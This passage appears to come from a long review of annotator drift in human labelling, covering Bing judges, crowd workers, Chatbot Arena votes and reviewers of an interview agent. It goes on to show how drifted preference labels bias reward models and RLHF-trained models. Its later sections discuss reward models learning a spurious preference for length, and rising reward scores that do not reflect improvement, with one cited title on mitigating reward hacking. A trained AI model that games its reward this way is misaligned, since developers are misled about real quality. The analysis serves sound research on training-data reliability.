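As a session went on, judges gave higher scores, varied them less and spent less time on each page. Thomas and colleagues think tired judges were probably assuming a page was adequate instead of checking it. They consider this a more likely explanation for the quicker work than practice, because scores also converged on favourable ones. Late at night, however, scores fell the longer judges worked.

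The first label in a session also influenced later ones. After a first label of "perfect", later labels were 47% more likely than usual to be "perfect". After a first label of "bad", they were 9% more likely to be "bad" and 14% less likely to be "perfect". The influence faded after about ten labels. The system mixed queries and pages at random, though it could not mix languages, so it is unlikely that some judges received better pages throughout.

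All of these shifts were smaller than the differences between judges. Even after adjusting for the time of day, a judge at the 25th percentile by average score was about 15 points below one at the 75th. Replacing one with the other could therefore change the scores by more than twice the gap between the harshest and most lenient hours. Both judges would have passed the same qualifying test, so a project that tracks how its annotators change but not which ones are working could miss the larger problem.

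Almost all of this evidence comes from ratings of one page at a time. Judges who chose between two pages of search results avoided some of the problems with rating scales, but in more than 50,000 comparisons, experienced judges favoured the page on the left by about 2%. Thomas and colleagues do not report whether comparisons varied with the time of day or the length of a session, so the table is a poor guide to how much preference labels would change.

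In research on whether judges agree with themselves, assessors in TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations, sometimes met a near-identical copy of a document they had already judged. They gave the copy a different label 15–24% of the time. In some collections, this became more likely as more time passed between the two judgements. Drift would produce such a rise, since ordinary inconsistency has no obvious reason to grow with time. Forgetting the guidelines would produce it too, and a project could remedy that by having its annotators reread them.

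### Changes that easy items hide

Abraham and colleagues analysed the logs of 3,000 Microsoft workers on the internal platform that Bing's labels also come from. The logs do not track any worker over time, but good and bad workers differed mainly on hard questions, which suggests that a decline in a worker's quality would show mainly on those questions too.

Suppose a worker's accuracy slipped from the level of the best of the nine groups to that of the third-best. Hidden checks drawn from the easiest ninth of the questions would show almost no change, but the worker's error rate on the hardest ninth would rise by 24 points. This assumes that people who decline come to resemble those who were always weaker, which can't be confirmed from the logs. A tired worker might instead make careless mistakes on easy questions. The questions in the logs ranged fairly evenly from easy to hard, so checks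 drawn only from the easy end would have left out much of the work.

Attention checks can also miss a decline in accuracy. In CIFAR-10H, where each annotator labelled 200 pictures, *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* found an annotator whose accuracy was high for the first hundred or so, dropped to about 15% for a short stretch, and then returned to its earlier level. That annotator passed nine of the ten attention checks. There was one check for every 20 pictures on average, so a short lapse can easily fall between checks.

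This case was hand-picked, but the researchers also screened all 2,571 annotators for one kind of change, a drop in accuracy of more than 10 percentage points between the first 100 pictures and the second 100. Only 18 annotators (0.7%) showed it, and half of these had passed the attention checks. Other annotators remained accurate on the same pictures, so harder images are unlikely to have caused the drops.

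If every annotator had a steady accuracy of 95%, close to the average of 94.9%, chance would explain perhaps one of the 18 large declines. Weaker annotators would show more declines by chance, because their scores vary more. Even if all 18 were genuine, large declines were rare within one short session of simple work. The screening would have missed smaller declines, as well as people who lapsed and recovered within the same half.

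### Workers whose quality held steady

*A Glimpse Far into the Future* provides the best evidence against widespread drift. It tracked individual workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk through three kinds of image task. One group described parts of images over nine months. The others wrote questions and answers about images, or checked such answers, over three months. The table gives average accuracy for workers who completed at least 100 tasks of each kind.

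| Task | Workers | Accuracy at start | Accuracy at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing images | 657 | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Writing questions and answers | 128 | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Checking answers | 177 | 88.1% | 89.0% |

The typical worker's accuracy moved by only about 3 points, up or down. Some of that would be chance.

Among workers who wrote at least 200 sets of questions and answers, accuracy on the first five sets also predicted accuracy on the last tenth, with an average error of 3.4 points. Assuming that every worker would match the group's average gave an error of 6.9 points. Each set required 14 questions with answers, so the prediction used about 70 items per worker, several times as many as a 20-item onboarding check.

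In an experiment with 1,134 workers, researchers tested whether people were doing only the minimum needed to get paid. They randomly set the accuracy required for payment at 70% or 96%, and told some workers their current score and the target. Average accuracy was between 93% and 95% in all four groups and the target had no significant effect, so the lower target evidently didn't make people work less carefully.

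The higher target did affect who stayed. Of the 267 workers who had the 96% target and could see their scores, 200 stopped working after falling below it. Some of the stability in this kind of work therefore comes from people leaving. The long-term records may also be more favourable because they cover only people who completed 100 tasks, and the platform had admitted only those with a 95% approval rating.

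This selection is a limited problem for someone buying labels, because the 657 long-term workers wrote 94.5% of the image descriptions and so their accuracy largely determined the quality of the dataset. The selection matters more for projects whose annotators can't leave so easily. A crowd worker can close a tedious task and choose another, while a contractor with a weekly quota may carry on when tired or bored.

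When accuracy is near 100%, a change in judgment barely shows. In logits, the fall from 97.9% to 96.6% is about 0.5, the same as the rise in severity that cut a borderline candidate's chance of passing from 62% to 50%. The same shift might therefore have been far more visible if the descriptions had been harder to get right. But this can't explain why the other two tasks were stable, because accuracy there started at about 88% and changed by less than 0.1 logits, up in one task and down in the other.

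Most of these accuracy figures rely on the majority verdict of other workers, so a change shared by the whole workforce might not have lowered them. To check, the researchers sent 15,000 descriptions and answers to new workers six months later. The new majority agreed with the old one 99.3% of the time, so the workers' shared standard hardly changed on factual questions about pictures.

Some changes made the work less useful but no less accurate. Workers repeated themselves more in their descriptions and questions, and about 7% of those describing images eventually wrote generic phrases that suited almost any picture. An annotator asked to explain each preference might similarly settle on a phrase such as "clearer and more detailed", which a reviewer could accept every time without learning whether the annotator had read the answers.

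These results are compatible with Bing's. The crowd-work study compared people's accuracy at different points in their time on a task, so effects of the hour or the weekday would have largely averaged out. A judge can be harsher every night and more lenient every afternoon without showing any long-term trend. The Bing study also measured ratings of web pages, where "good" and "excellent" can both be reasonable, while the crowd-work study measured errors such as a caption mentioning a sailboat that isn't in the picture.

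The difference in tasks probably also explains much of the contrast with the English exam. Exam markers must decide how much a weak argument matters in a fluent essay, and they may weigh it differently a year later. The crowd workers repeated one factual task with unchanged instructions, often within a few months. Because the exam markers also had longer for their habits to change, the records can't separate the effect of the task from that of time.

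Preference labelling can resemble either kind of work. Finding which of two answers gives the wrong date is much like checking a caption, and I expect most people to stay about as good at it for months. Choosing between two accurate replies to someone who has just lost a job is closer to marking essays. An annotator who became harsher overall would judge both replies more harshly, so the choice would stay the same, but the annotator might still come to value warmth more and practical advice less. Neither the exam records nor the crowd-work logs measured this kind of change.

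## How judgments of unchanged AI outputs changed over time

Chatbot Arena is a public website where people compare language models. A visitor writes a prompt, gets answers from two models side by side, and votes that one is better, that they tie, or that both are bad. The site names the models only after the vote. Voting on these answers is much closer to preference labelling than marking exams or checking captions is. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) used more than a year of these votes in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* to test whether people had changed how they judge AI.

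The researchers counted only votes between models whose versions stay fixed. These were either dated versions that a company publishes as unchanging, such as gpt-4-0613, or models whose weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) anyone can download. This left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs of models, cast between May 2023 and August 2024. The answers still varied because visitors wrote their own prompts. The public log contains no prompts or answers, so the researchers could check for changes in them only indirectly.

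### Why a voter might reject both answers

Chen and colleagues assume that a voter sees each answer as having a certain quality, $q_A$ and $q_B$, and has a threshold $r$ that an answer must reach to be acceptable. Leaving ties aside, the voter chooses "both are bad" when

$$\max(q_A, q_B) < r$$

and otherwise votes for the better answer.

Suppose a voter would score answer A 6 out of 10 and answer B 4. If the voter's threshold for a good answer is 5, the voter chooses A. If the threshold rises to 7, the vote becomes "both are bad", although the voter still thinks A is better. The vote also becomes "both are bad" if the threshold stays at 5 but the voter reads more closely, notices mistakes, and now scores the answers 4 and 2. The researchers call the voter "pickier" in either case, and the votes can't show which happened. Answers could also get worse for reasons unrelated to the voter, such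 as harder prompts, different settings on the company's servers, or a redesigned page.

A higher threshold could also change how often the stronger model wins the remaining votes. Suppose the stronger model wins 67 of 100 votes that name a winner, and 20 of those 100 votes change to "both are bad". If those 20 were split in the same proportion as the rest, the stronger model still wins 67% of the remaining votes. If they were split evenly, its share rises to 71%. A higher threshold therefore doesn't guarantee that the ranking stays the same, so the researchers had to test that separately.

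### What happened to the votes

The models on the site improved a great deal, so comparing all the votes from 2023 with all those from 2024 would mix better answers with stricter voters. Chen and colleagues instead gave each pair of models its own starting level, $\alpha_p$, and estimated a common monthly change, $\beta$:

$$\text{share of "both are bad"} = \alpha_p + \beta \times \text{months since May 2023}$$

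Only changes in the votes on the same pair can affect $\beta$. The estimate was 1.71 percentage points a month, when "both are bad" made up 17.1% of votes on average. A simpler comparison also shows an increase. Among the fourteen pairs that received at least 50 votes both in May–October 2023 and in February–August 2024, the "both are bad" share rose in every pair, and from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

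The exact rate is less certain than the direction. Of all the votes, 92% were cast in 2024, and the typical pair received votes for only about two months, so the long trend comes from many short, overlapping records. In the month-by-month estimates, the share was 17.8 points higher in August 2024 than in May 2023, a rise of about 1.2 points a month. Among pairs with at least six months of votes, mostly older open models, the share rose by 1.10 points a month.

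The change barely showed in the site's overall figures because voters became harsher as the models improved, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. "Both are bad" made up 19.4% of all votes in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024. An average model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against an average one from May 2023.

The extra rejections replaced votes for one answer or the other, while the share of ties hardly changed. If people tended to judge differences as smaller with experience, we might expect more ties on fixed pairs. The nearly constant share of ties gives some support to Meta's explanation for the rise in "negligibly better" labels for Llama 2, although Meta's annotators were paid and used a different scale.

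From January to August 2024, the stronger model's share of votes that picked a winner showed no trend. The estimated change was 0.00 points a month, with a 95% interval of −1.9 to 1.9 points for the whole period. The share of "Both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points over the same months.

In the 2023 data, however, the stronger model's share fell during the first months, at one point to 9.4 points below its May 2023 level, and from December it stayed 4.1 to 6.0 points below. Few people voted in that period and they compared a small set of early models, so the fall may be weak evidence about voters in general. But we would also expect the share to fall if voters became less attentive or less able to tell good answers from bad ones. The evidence that comparisons were stable therefore covers about eight months.

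### Prompts, servers and the page

Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis in 28 ways. The monthly rise ranged from 0.97 to 2.61 points and was statistically significant in all but one analysis. That analysis covered prompts that many people had submitted, and its estimate was 1.61 points, but it had too few votes to reach significance.

| Votes included or adjustment made | Rise in "both are bad" per month (points) |
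|---|---|
| All votes on fixed pairs | 1.71 |
| Adjusted for language, subject and difficulty of prompts | 1.63 |
| Easy English prompts with a single exchange | 1.30 |
| Dated OpenAI and Anthropic versions only | 1.41 |
| Models with downloadable weights only | 2.12 |
| Models with stable answer length only | 1.16 |
| Within periods between major changes to the page | 2.61 |
| Within periods between any changes to the page | 1.03 |

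The adjustment for prompts uses each prompt's language, flags for code and mathematics, and seven tags that a language model assigned afterwards, such as whether the prompt needed specialist knowledge. With details of the conversation added, these features explain only 2% of the variation in votes on the same pair. The researchers calculated that if unmeasured features were as closely tied to the trend as the measured ones, all of them together would have to explain 23% of the variation to make the trend disappear. That seems unlikely, though the full text of a prompt surely affects a vote more than a few tags can capture.

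The evidence on servers is less clear. When a company changes a model's settings, the length of its answers often changes. Only eight of the 40 models the researchers checked had a stable answer length. Answers from llama-3-70b-instruct, for example, grew by about 6% a month, even after the researchers adjusted for the opponent and prompt length. Visitors may have started asking for longer answers, or the settings may have changed. Pairs of models with stable lengths still show a clear but smaller rise, so some of the overall trend could come from changes in the answers.

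Changes to the page are a less likely cause. Use of "Both are bad" shifted about as much around arbitrary dates as around the eleven major changes. But the researchers knew only when programmers had changed the code, which may differ from when visitors saw the new page.

### The same voters and the newcomers

Each voter in the log has a code based on their network address. Everyone in an office may share a code, and one person may have different codes at home and on a phone, so a code is only a rough stand-in for a person. Chen and colleagues found 24,508 codes that appeared over at least a month. When they compared each code's votes only with its own earlier votes, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.90 points a month.

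The closest match to annotator drift comes from 1,292 voters who judged the same pair of models more than a month apart. They became harsher by 2.30 points a month. The range of uncertainty is wide (about 1.0 to 3.6 points) but excludes zero. The prompts differed between votes, so the result does not show voters changing their minds about the same item.

Voters who joined later were also stricter. In voters' first recorded votes, "both are bad" was 1.25 points more common for every month later that a person arrived. These voters had no earlier votes on the site that could have changed their standard, so they probably brought it with them. If the same happens in paid work, replacing long-serving annotators won't restore a project's original standard.

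People may have voted more harshly because they got used to better AI. Votes were harsher when the average quality of the site's models was higher, but that average rose almost steadily over time (its correlation with date was 0.99), so the data can't separate its effect from that of anything else that grew over those months. Votes were not harsher straight after people saw an answer from a strong model, as they should have been if a good answer simply made the next one look worse. A standard that builds up over many encounters with AI, including some outside the site, fits the results better.

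Finally, the researchers tested whether verdicts on different models moved together. For each of 18 models with many judgments, they estimated the monthly changes using only pairs that did not involve that model, then subtracted those changes from the model's own results. For example, if rejections of a model's pairs rose from 15% to 21% while rejections of other pairs rose by 5 points over the same period, the adjusted rise would be 1 point. Before the adjustment, rejections rose significantly for 17 of the 18 models, and the average change was 1.40 points a month. After it, the average was 0.19 points, and rejections still rose significantly for three models and fell for one.

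This is strong evidence that the models did not each get worse for their own reasons. It doesn't prove that voters caused the shared part of the change, because harder prompts across the whole site would also have affected every model. Attributing it to voters depends on the checks on prompts and the page. The result also suggests that a project can measure a change in annotators' standards on fixed material and remove it from results on other material.

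Arena's voters were unpaid volunteers who received no guidelines, training or feedback, and the records stop in August 2024. Paid annotators who follow written rules might drift less, but they also read far more answers than most website visitors, which could make them drift more. The study shows that absolute verdicts on fixed models can change a lot in a year, but labelling projects can't use it to predict their own rate of drift.

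### One research idea, rated twice

In a much smaller experiment, *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate seven research ideas on two occasions, typically about three weeks apart. Six ideas came from an AI system. The seventh, the control, came from a published paper in the participant's field and was exactly the same both times. Participants did not know that an idea would be repeated.

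Between the two waves, the researchers tuned the AI system's scoring to the first set of ratings and had it choose six ideas again from the same pool of 100. The new selection scored 0.29 points higher on a ten-point scale, but the unchanged control rose by 0.44 points. When the researchers subtracted each participant's change on the control from their change on the AI ideas, the average result was a drop of 0.16 points.

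The logic is sound, but the estimates are too imprecise to show that standards had changed. The 95% interval for the control's rise ran from −0.12 to 1.01, so the rise may have been due to chance. The interval for the corrected result ran from −0.77 to 0.45, so the tuned system could still have been better by almost half a point. Changes in participants' ratings of the control had a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. With that much variation, a study would need about 200 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a true shift of 0.44.

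The AI ideas also show less sign of a general shift than the control does. On average, 2.8 of the six ideas appeared in both waves. Ratings of the ideas that appeared in only one wave rose by 0.57 points before correction. The overall gain was only 0.29, so ratings of the repeated AI ideas must have stayed roughly level, though this is approximate because the overlap differed between participants. In a separate group of 24 people who rated all seven ideas twice, the average rise was 0.13, which was not statistically significant either.

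The human-written idea may have looked better after people had read more AI-generated ones. Zhang, Wang and Chen consider this explanation, but their study design can't isolate it. They also found no significant change in how much weight participants gave to criteria such as originality and clarity. Any drift was probably in leniency rather than in priorities, and in the opposite direction from Arena's.

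### Inconsistency is common, but it isn't drift

It is normal for an annotator to give quite different scores to the same or similar items. In the Duke study, a change of less than about 4.4 points out of 10 for a single participant could be ordinary noise. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that when an annotator in PRISM rated two similar prompts, the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 20% of cases. In PluriHarms, a dataset of ratings of how harmful prompts are, the figure was 36%.

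Some of those gaps were justified because four of the seven pairs of prompts in PluriHarms differed in meaning. But on the three pairs that differed only in wording, 17% of annotators' scores were still more than 30 points apart.

PRISM also contains some exact repeats. One annotator rated the same exchange, in which a user says "Hello" and the model offers to help, three times, scoring it 10, then 50, then 100. These scores rise, but more likely because the annotator had no real opinion about a greeting and gave a number only because the form required one. Drift would move many items in the same direction, as happened on Arena's fixed pairs.

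Inconsistent annotators can still make a project's rating standard appear to change when its workforce changes. In PluriHarms, the less consistent annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful, on average, than the more consistent ones. Removing the less consistent annotators halfway through a project would therefore raise its harm ratings, even if the remaining annotators judged exactly as before. Ghafouri and colleagues found that filtering out such annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. They leave open whether the filtered labels would train a better model.

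### How a new reviewer hid an improvement

A change in reviewers can affect scores as much as the change a company wants to measure. In a preliminary working paper, *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) studied an AI agent that conducts job interviews by voice and video. Between March and August 2026, reviewers scored 2,611 recordings against a checklist that included pauses, interruptions and frozen video. Average scores rose by only 0.002 standard deviations a month, so the agent seemed not to have improved.

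One reviewer, A, had scored every batch and worked alone until late May. A second, B, then joined and took about half of each batch. On the same batches, B's scores were 0.79 standard deviations lower than A's. The change in the average therefore had two parts:

$$\text{change in average} = \text{change in agent} + \text{change in B's share} \times (-0.79)$$

B scored 43% of the recordings in the 10 August batch but none in early May, which lowered the average by 0.34 between the two. Adjusted scores rose by 0.48 over the same period, so the raw average rose by only about 0.13. From March to August, adjusted scores rose by 0.53 standard deviations.

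B was harsher than A on some measures but not all. B scored pauses 1.40 standard deviations lower than A, but the two agreed closely on whether the video had frozen, and B reported fewer critical failures. The reviewers differed most when judging how much of something was too much, so adding a fixed number of points to all of B's scores would have corrected some and distorted others.

This is evidence of workforce change, not annotator drift. The adjustment assumes that each reviewer's severity stayed constant. Zhang and Esposito could test only the gap between the reviewers, which varied from 0.53 to 0.90 standard deviations across nine batches, more than chance would easily explain. The gap showed no trend, and A's scores also rose when taken alone, so a drift in B's standard can't account for the improvement. But the scores would have risen in the same way if both reviewers had gradually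 become more tolerant of the agent's pauses.

Support requests provide some outside evidence that the agent did improve. Requests about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to requests about technical problems. But only some dissatisfied candidates complain, and the mix of candidates changed over the summer, so this is better evidence that the agent improved than of how much it improved.

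### Is a changed standard a worse one?

A changing standard, which we have so far treated as a measurement fault, may also be a sign that people have learned what to look for. The best-known evidence comes from *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024), a study of nine people with coding experience who built automatic checks for a language model's output as it extracted names from 100 tweets. Participants had to state their criteria to grade the outputs, but they often couldn't do so until they had graded some. Shankar and colleagues called the resulting changes "criteria drift".

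Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output. One had not thought about hashtags until some outputs kept the symbol and others dropped it, and remarked, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Another twice gave a bad grade to an output that seemed acceptable, just to stay consistent with earlier grades. This is a serious objection to holding annotators to their first standard, because a project that rewards them for repeating their old labels may get consistent data that no longer reflects what they think.

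The best reason for caution comes from the same study. Two participants began with a rule that every extracted name must be a proper noun. After seeing the model often break this rule, they wanted to require only that most of the names be proper nouns. Perhaps the original rule was too strict, but they may also have lowered their standard to suit the model. If annotators do this during training, the model's mistakes influence what it is then rewarded for.

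*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) raises a similar doubt. After seeing outputs, participants became more inclined to add criteria about formatting and readability. These criteria may be useful, or they may reflect what stood out in those particular outputs. According to the paper, this is more worrying in experts, who had already set criteria based on their knowledge, than in ordinary users, whose needs may become clear only when they see an answer.

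In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators of chatbot answers became more familiar with the criteria over two rounds, but not necessarily more accurate. In one case, they seemed to value apparent effort and length more than factual accuracy. Someone who saw only the change in their ratings could have mistaken it for learning.

Whether a change is legitimate also depends on whose standard the labels are meant to record. Participants in Shankar and colleagues' study were free to revise their own criteria, but an annotator hired to apply a developer's guidelines should use a new criterion, even a sensible one, only if the developer adopts it for everyone. Projects such as Community Alignment ask for personal opinions, so a sincere change of mind belongs in their data.

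Even when a new labelling standard is better, mixing its labels with those made under the old one can contaminate a dataset. Suppose annotators accept 90% of answers in January and 80% of equally good answers in August. Pooling equal numbers of labels from each month gives an acceptance rate of 85%, which no annotator's standard ever produced if the change was sudden. A developer who wants to satisfy current users would give more weight to the August labels, but one who wants to know whether the model improved over the year needs to hold the standard fixed. As Chen and colleagues point out, whether drift helps or hurts depends on what the labels are for, so projects need to record when each label was made.

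Some tools are now designed on the assumption that criteria will change during the work. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) describes one that derives scoring rules from the outputs people have examined, rather than requiring a full set in advance. This approach suits a developer who is still deciding what to reward. It is harder to apply when hundreds of annotators work in parallel, because each could learn something different.

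### What comparisons protect against

Arena's results for 2024 fit the algebra of severity in the previous section, where becoming equally harsher towards two answers does not change the choice between them. This is a good reason to prefer comparisons to ratings when a developer will pool data over many months. But the protection against drift has limits, even apart from the unexplained fall in 2023.

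The stronger model's win rate can stay flat even when people's preferences change. If voters come to like shorter answers, the stronger model will win more often when its answer is the shorter one and less often when it is the longer one. The average could stay at 67% while many individual preferences reverse. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their pooled figure could conceal such changes. The criteria in the Duke study were stable, but that offers only slight reassurance because the study lasted weeks and could have missed small shifts.

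Many comparison tasks also include an absolute judgment. Some ask how much better the chosen answer is, or let annotators reject both. If a project discards pairs in which both answers are rated bad, a rising standard for acceptable answers changes which comparisons reach the training data. The share of "both bad" votes on Arena's fourteen long-running pairs rose by 7.8 percentage points, so a project with the same shift would lose about 78 more of every 1,000 comparisons. It would mainly lose comparisons on prompts that both models handled badly, which are often where a developer most wants the model to improve.

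Comparisons also cannot fully replace ratings. A choice between two dangerous answers shows which one an annotator prefers, but not that both are unacceptable. Chen and colleagues suggest asking for a choice and a separate verdict on acceptability every time. The project could then keep the choices from pairs that annotators reject, and correct the verdicts for drift using a fixed set of items that annotators judge in each period.

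## What drifted labels do to reward models and trained models

How much bad preference labels harm a trained model depends largely on whether the errors are random or systematic. Random errors mostly weaken what a reward model learns, while drift in what annotators value can lead it to learn something false, such as that longer answers are better.

Suppose annotators would choose answer A over answer B with probability $p$, but record the opposite choice by accident in a share $e$ of cases, perhaps by pressing the wrong key. A label then favours A if an annotator chose A and recorded it correctly, or chose B and recorded it wrongly. The share of labels that favour A is

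$$p(1-e) + (1-p)e = (1-2e)p + e$$

If $p$ is 0.8, this share is 0.74 when $e$ is 0.1 and 0.68 when $e$ is 0.2. A stays ahead for any $e$ below one half, but the gap between the reward model's learned scores shrinks from 1.39 with no errors to 1.05 and then to 0.75. If two answers are equally good, random errors leave the split at 50%.

Suppose two answers are equally good but one is longer. Annotators split evenly in the first half of a project, then choose the longer answer 70% of the time in the second half. The pooled rate is 60%, so the reward model learns a bonus for length of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. A reviewer would struggle to find the fault in any single label, because either choice is defensible.

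More data helps with random errors but not with drift. With 100 labels on such pairs, the observed share will usually fall within about 10 points of 60%, so the reward model might not learn the preference for length. With 10,000 labels, the margin is about 1 point, and the model will almost certainly learn it. Extra labels don't fully correct random errors either. In the earlier example, the observed share approaches 68% rather than 80% as labels are added. But most labels still favour the right answer, and the errors don't favour any particular kind of answer.

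A bonus for length can reverse the order of other pairs. With the same drift, a shorter answer that deserves a lead of 0.3 ends up about 0.1 behind. The usual test of a reward model, how well it predicts labels held back from training, would not reveal the problem. Among equally good answers, a model that always favours the longer one matches 60% of the project's held-back labels, while a model with no preference matches 50%. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* calls this a blind spot in current evaluations, since the held-back labels come from the same annotators.

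### How training can enlarge a small bonus

When a developer trains a language model against a reward model, a penalty usually discourages it from moving too far from its starting point. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* gives a rule for the ideal result of such training. If drift adds $\Delta r$ to the reward gap between two answers, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty, the model's odds of writing the favoured answer rather than the other grow by a factor of

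$$\exp(\Delta r/\lambda)$$

With a bonus of 0.41 and a penalty strength of 0.5, a model that would otherwise write the longer and shorter answers equally often would write the longer one about 69% of the time. With a penalty strength of 0.1, it would write the longer one about 98% of the time, although even the later annotators chose the longer answer only 70% of the time.

Real training rarely reaches this ideal, and a reward model fitted to many pairs only approximates the preference on each one. The rule also amplifies real differences in quality, which is the purpose of the training. Random errors shrink reward gaps, but a developer who weakens the penalty to compensate also enlarges the length bonus. The language model may also write longer answers than any that annotators compared, and the reward model may keep rewarding the extra length.

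### Independent and correlated errors

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* shows that drift can survive averaging even when annotators neither influence each other nor work under the same conditions. Let $f$ be the share of labels that annotators give in a changed state, such as fatigue or distress, and let $\delta$ be the change in their probability of choosing a given answer. The pooled preference then moves by $f\delta$. In the length example, the probability shifts by 20 points for half of the labels, so the pooled rate moves by 10 points. This shift remains even if the annotators' errors are entirely independent, because the average of independent errors converges to their shared mean.

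Annotators with the same employer, schedule and run of distressing prompts may make similar errors, so their labels carry less information than the same number of independent ones. In the paper's illustration, 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200 and give one label each. With a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the 1,000 labels carry as much information as about 48 independent ones.

One of the paper's examples has a pooled shift of 3 percentage points, which adds about 0.12 to the reward gap between two equal answers. With 1,000 independent labels, the standard error of a share near 50% is about 1.6 points, so an analyst might just notice the shift. If the labels are correlated and equivalent to only 48 independent ones, the standard error is about 7 points, and the shift would be lost in the noise. Correlation therefore makes drift harder to detect without making it larger.

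The paper did not test any of this on real labels. Its figures are illustrative, and it notes that nobody has directly measured the correlation among annotators in RLHF. Its more specific hypothesis is that people under sustained strain come to prefer answers that validate the user's feelings immediately and delay advice. The public evidence of strain comes mostly from content moderation and safety labelling, not from preference comparisons.

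The paper also proposes a pilot study to look for this style of answer in three successive versions of an open model, Tulu 3 8B. The pilot could show whether the style is measurable, but not whether annotators' distress caused it. Testing that directly would require records of what each annotator saw and chose, which companies keep private. The algebra applies to any shared shift in preferences, so it holds even if the hypothesis about strain is wrong.

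### Experiments that damage good labels

Researchers usually study bad labels by corrupting an existing dataset. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) trained T5-Large (770 million parameters) to summarise Reddit posts and to reply as a helpful assistant. They used direct preference optimisation with a penalty strength of 0.5. They also used a larger reward model to supply the labels they treated as correct and, later, to measure how often the trained model beat its starting version.

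They added three kinds of error at rates from 5% to 50%. The first reversed labels at random, the second made mistakes more likely on close pairs, and the third added random errors to the reward model's scores. All three did similar harm at the same rate. Below 30%, raising the error rate by 10 points lowered the win rate by less than 10 points, but above 40% the same increase reduced it by 20–30 points. Even with 45% of labels wrong, the trained model beat its starting version more than half the time. None of the errors consistently favoured one type of answer, such as long or flattering answers.

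More recent experiments have examined the reward model itself. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) swapped labels in Anthropic's dataset of about 160,000 comparisons, which came from its work on a helpful and harmless assistant. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) corrupted graded preferences, which record how much better one answer is.

| Study | Corruption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wu, model with 86 million parameters | Random swaps | Average reward gap halves at 16% swapped |
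| Wu, model with 2 billion parameters | Random swaps | Average reward gap halves at 33% swapped |
| Wu, both models | 30% of pairs swapped, those with the largest reward gaps | Reward gap largely survives |
| Wu, both models | 30% of pairs swapped, those with the smallest reward gaps | Reward gap nearly disappears |
| *Beyond Binary Preferences* | Random labels, 25% and 50% | Benchmark accuracy falls from 84.3% to 80.4% and 75.7% |
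| *Beyond Binary Preferences* | "Systematic shift" in ratings | Benchmark accuracy stays between 80.8% and 84.6% |

The two studies' rates aren't directly comparable, because one swaps labels and *Beyond Binary Preferences* replaces them with random ones. Swapping 50% of two-way labels reduces them to pure chance, whereas random replacement does so only at 100%. Some random labels are correct by luck, so for a choice between two answers, replacing half of the labels at random is equivalent to swapping about a quarter of them.

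In Wu's experiment, swapping 10% of the training labels reduced the reward model's agreement with the original labels on test pairs by only 0.9 points, which made agreement a poor warning sign. Statistical tests detected the damage at that level, but they required several trained models and one trained on clean labels for comparison. A developer with a single dataset of uncertain quality doesn't have these.

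Wu also tested how the smaller model affects the answers that users would see. For each of 200 prompts, a language model wrote 64 answers, and a reward model chose the one it scored highest. Even when the reward model had been trained with half its labels swapped, the scores it gave its chosen answers rose as the number of candidates grew. But a reward model trained on the original labels rated that model's choices no better than answers picked at random. The test covered selection, not reinforcement learning, and the judge was itself trained on imperfect human labels, but it shows that a rising reward score can be worthless as evidence of improvement.

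Random errors may strengthen a bias that the labels already contain, even though, unlike directional errors, they don't introduce one. As random swaps increased from none to 30%, the correlation between an answer's length and its reward rose from 0.16 to 0.29, although the swaps didn't favour longer answers. Length may be easier to learn than subtler signs of quality, so it may have had more influence once the other signals became weaker.

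### Does tolerance of noise extend to drift?

These experiments give some support to the common view that reward models tolerate noisy labels well. Wu cites earlier work in which randomly reversing labels had little effect when fewer than 30–40% were reversed. But most of the evidence for this tolerance comes from tests with random errors. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026), for example, describes randomly swapping the labels on a fixed share of pairs as a standard protocol. This spreads the errors evenly over long and short answers, so it can't show how a model responds to annotators' growing preference for length.

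The stable results in *Beyond Binary Preferences* are better evidence against the worry about drift because they come from a systematic error. But the paper describes this as a calibration error, and an annotator who overstates every preference has a calibration error while still choosing the same answers. A reward model could be robust to that error and still learn to prefer longer answers from annotators who had begun to choose them.

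Drift is also likely to affect close pairs first. A slight increase in an annotator's preference for long answers will seldom make them choose a long, false answer over a short, correct one, but it may easily decide between two good answers. Wu's results suggest that errors on close pairs do the most damage. The experiment was extreme because it reversed every label on the closest 30% of pairs, while drift would reverse only some. A better test would strengthen one preference, such as that for longer answers, by a few points at a time and measure how the trained model's answers change.

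### When a correction makes drift worse

Some training methods try to remove the effect of random errors. One of them, robust direct preference optimisation, assumes a known error rate $e$. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives its penalty for each label as

$$L_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-e)\,L_{\text{recorded}} - e\,L_{\text{reversed}}}{1-2e}$$

Here $L_{\text{recorded}}$ is the ordinary penalty for the recorded label, and $L_{\text{reversed}}$ is the penalty for the opposite label. With enough data, the method turns an observed share $q$ into $(q-e)/(1-2e)$. If $q$ is 0.68 and $e$ is 0.2, this gives 0.8, the true preference in the first example.

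But the same correction makes the length example worse. The observed share there is 60% because of drift, not random errors. A developer who assumed a 20% error rate would correct it to 67%, further from the true 50%, and the unwanted bonus would rise from 0.41 to 0.69.

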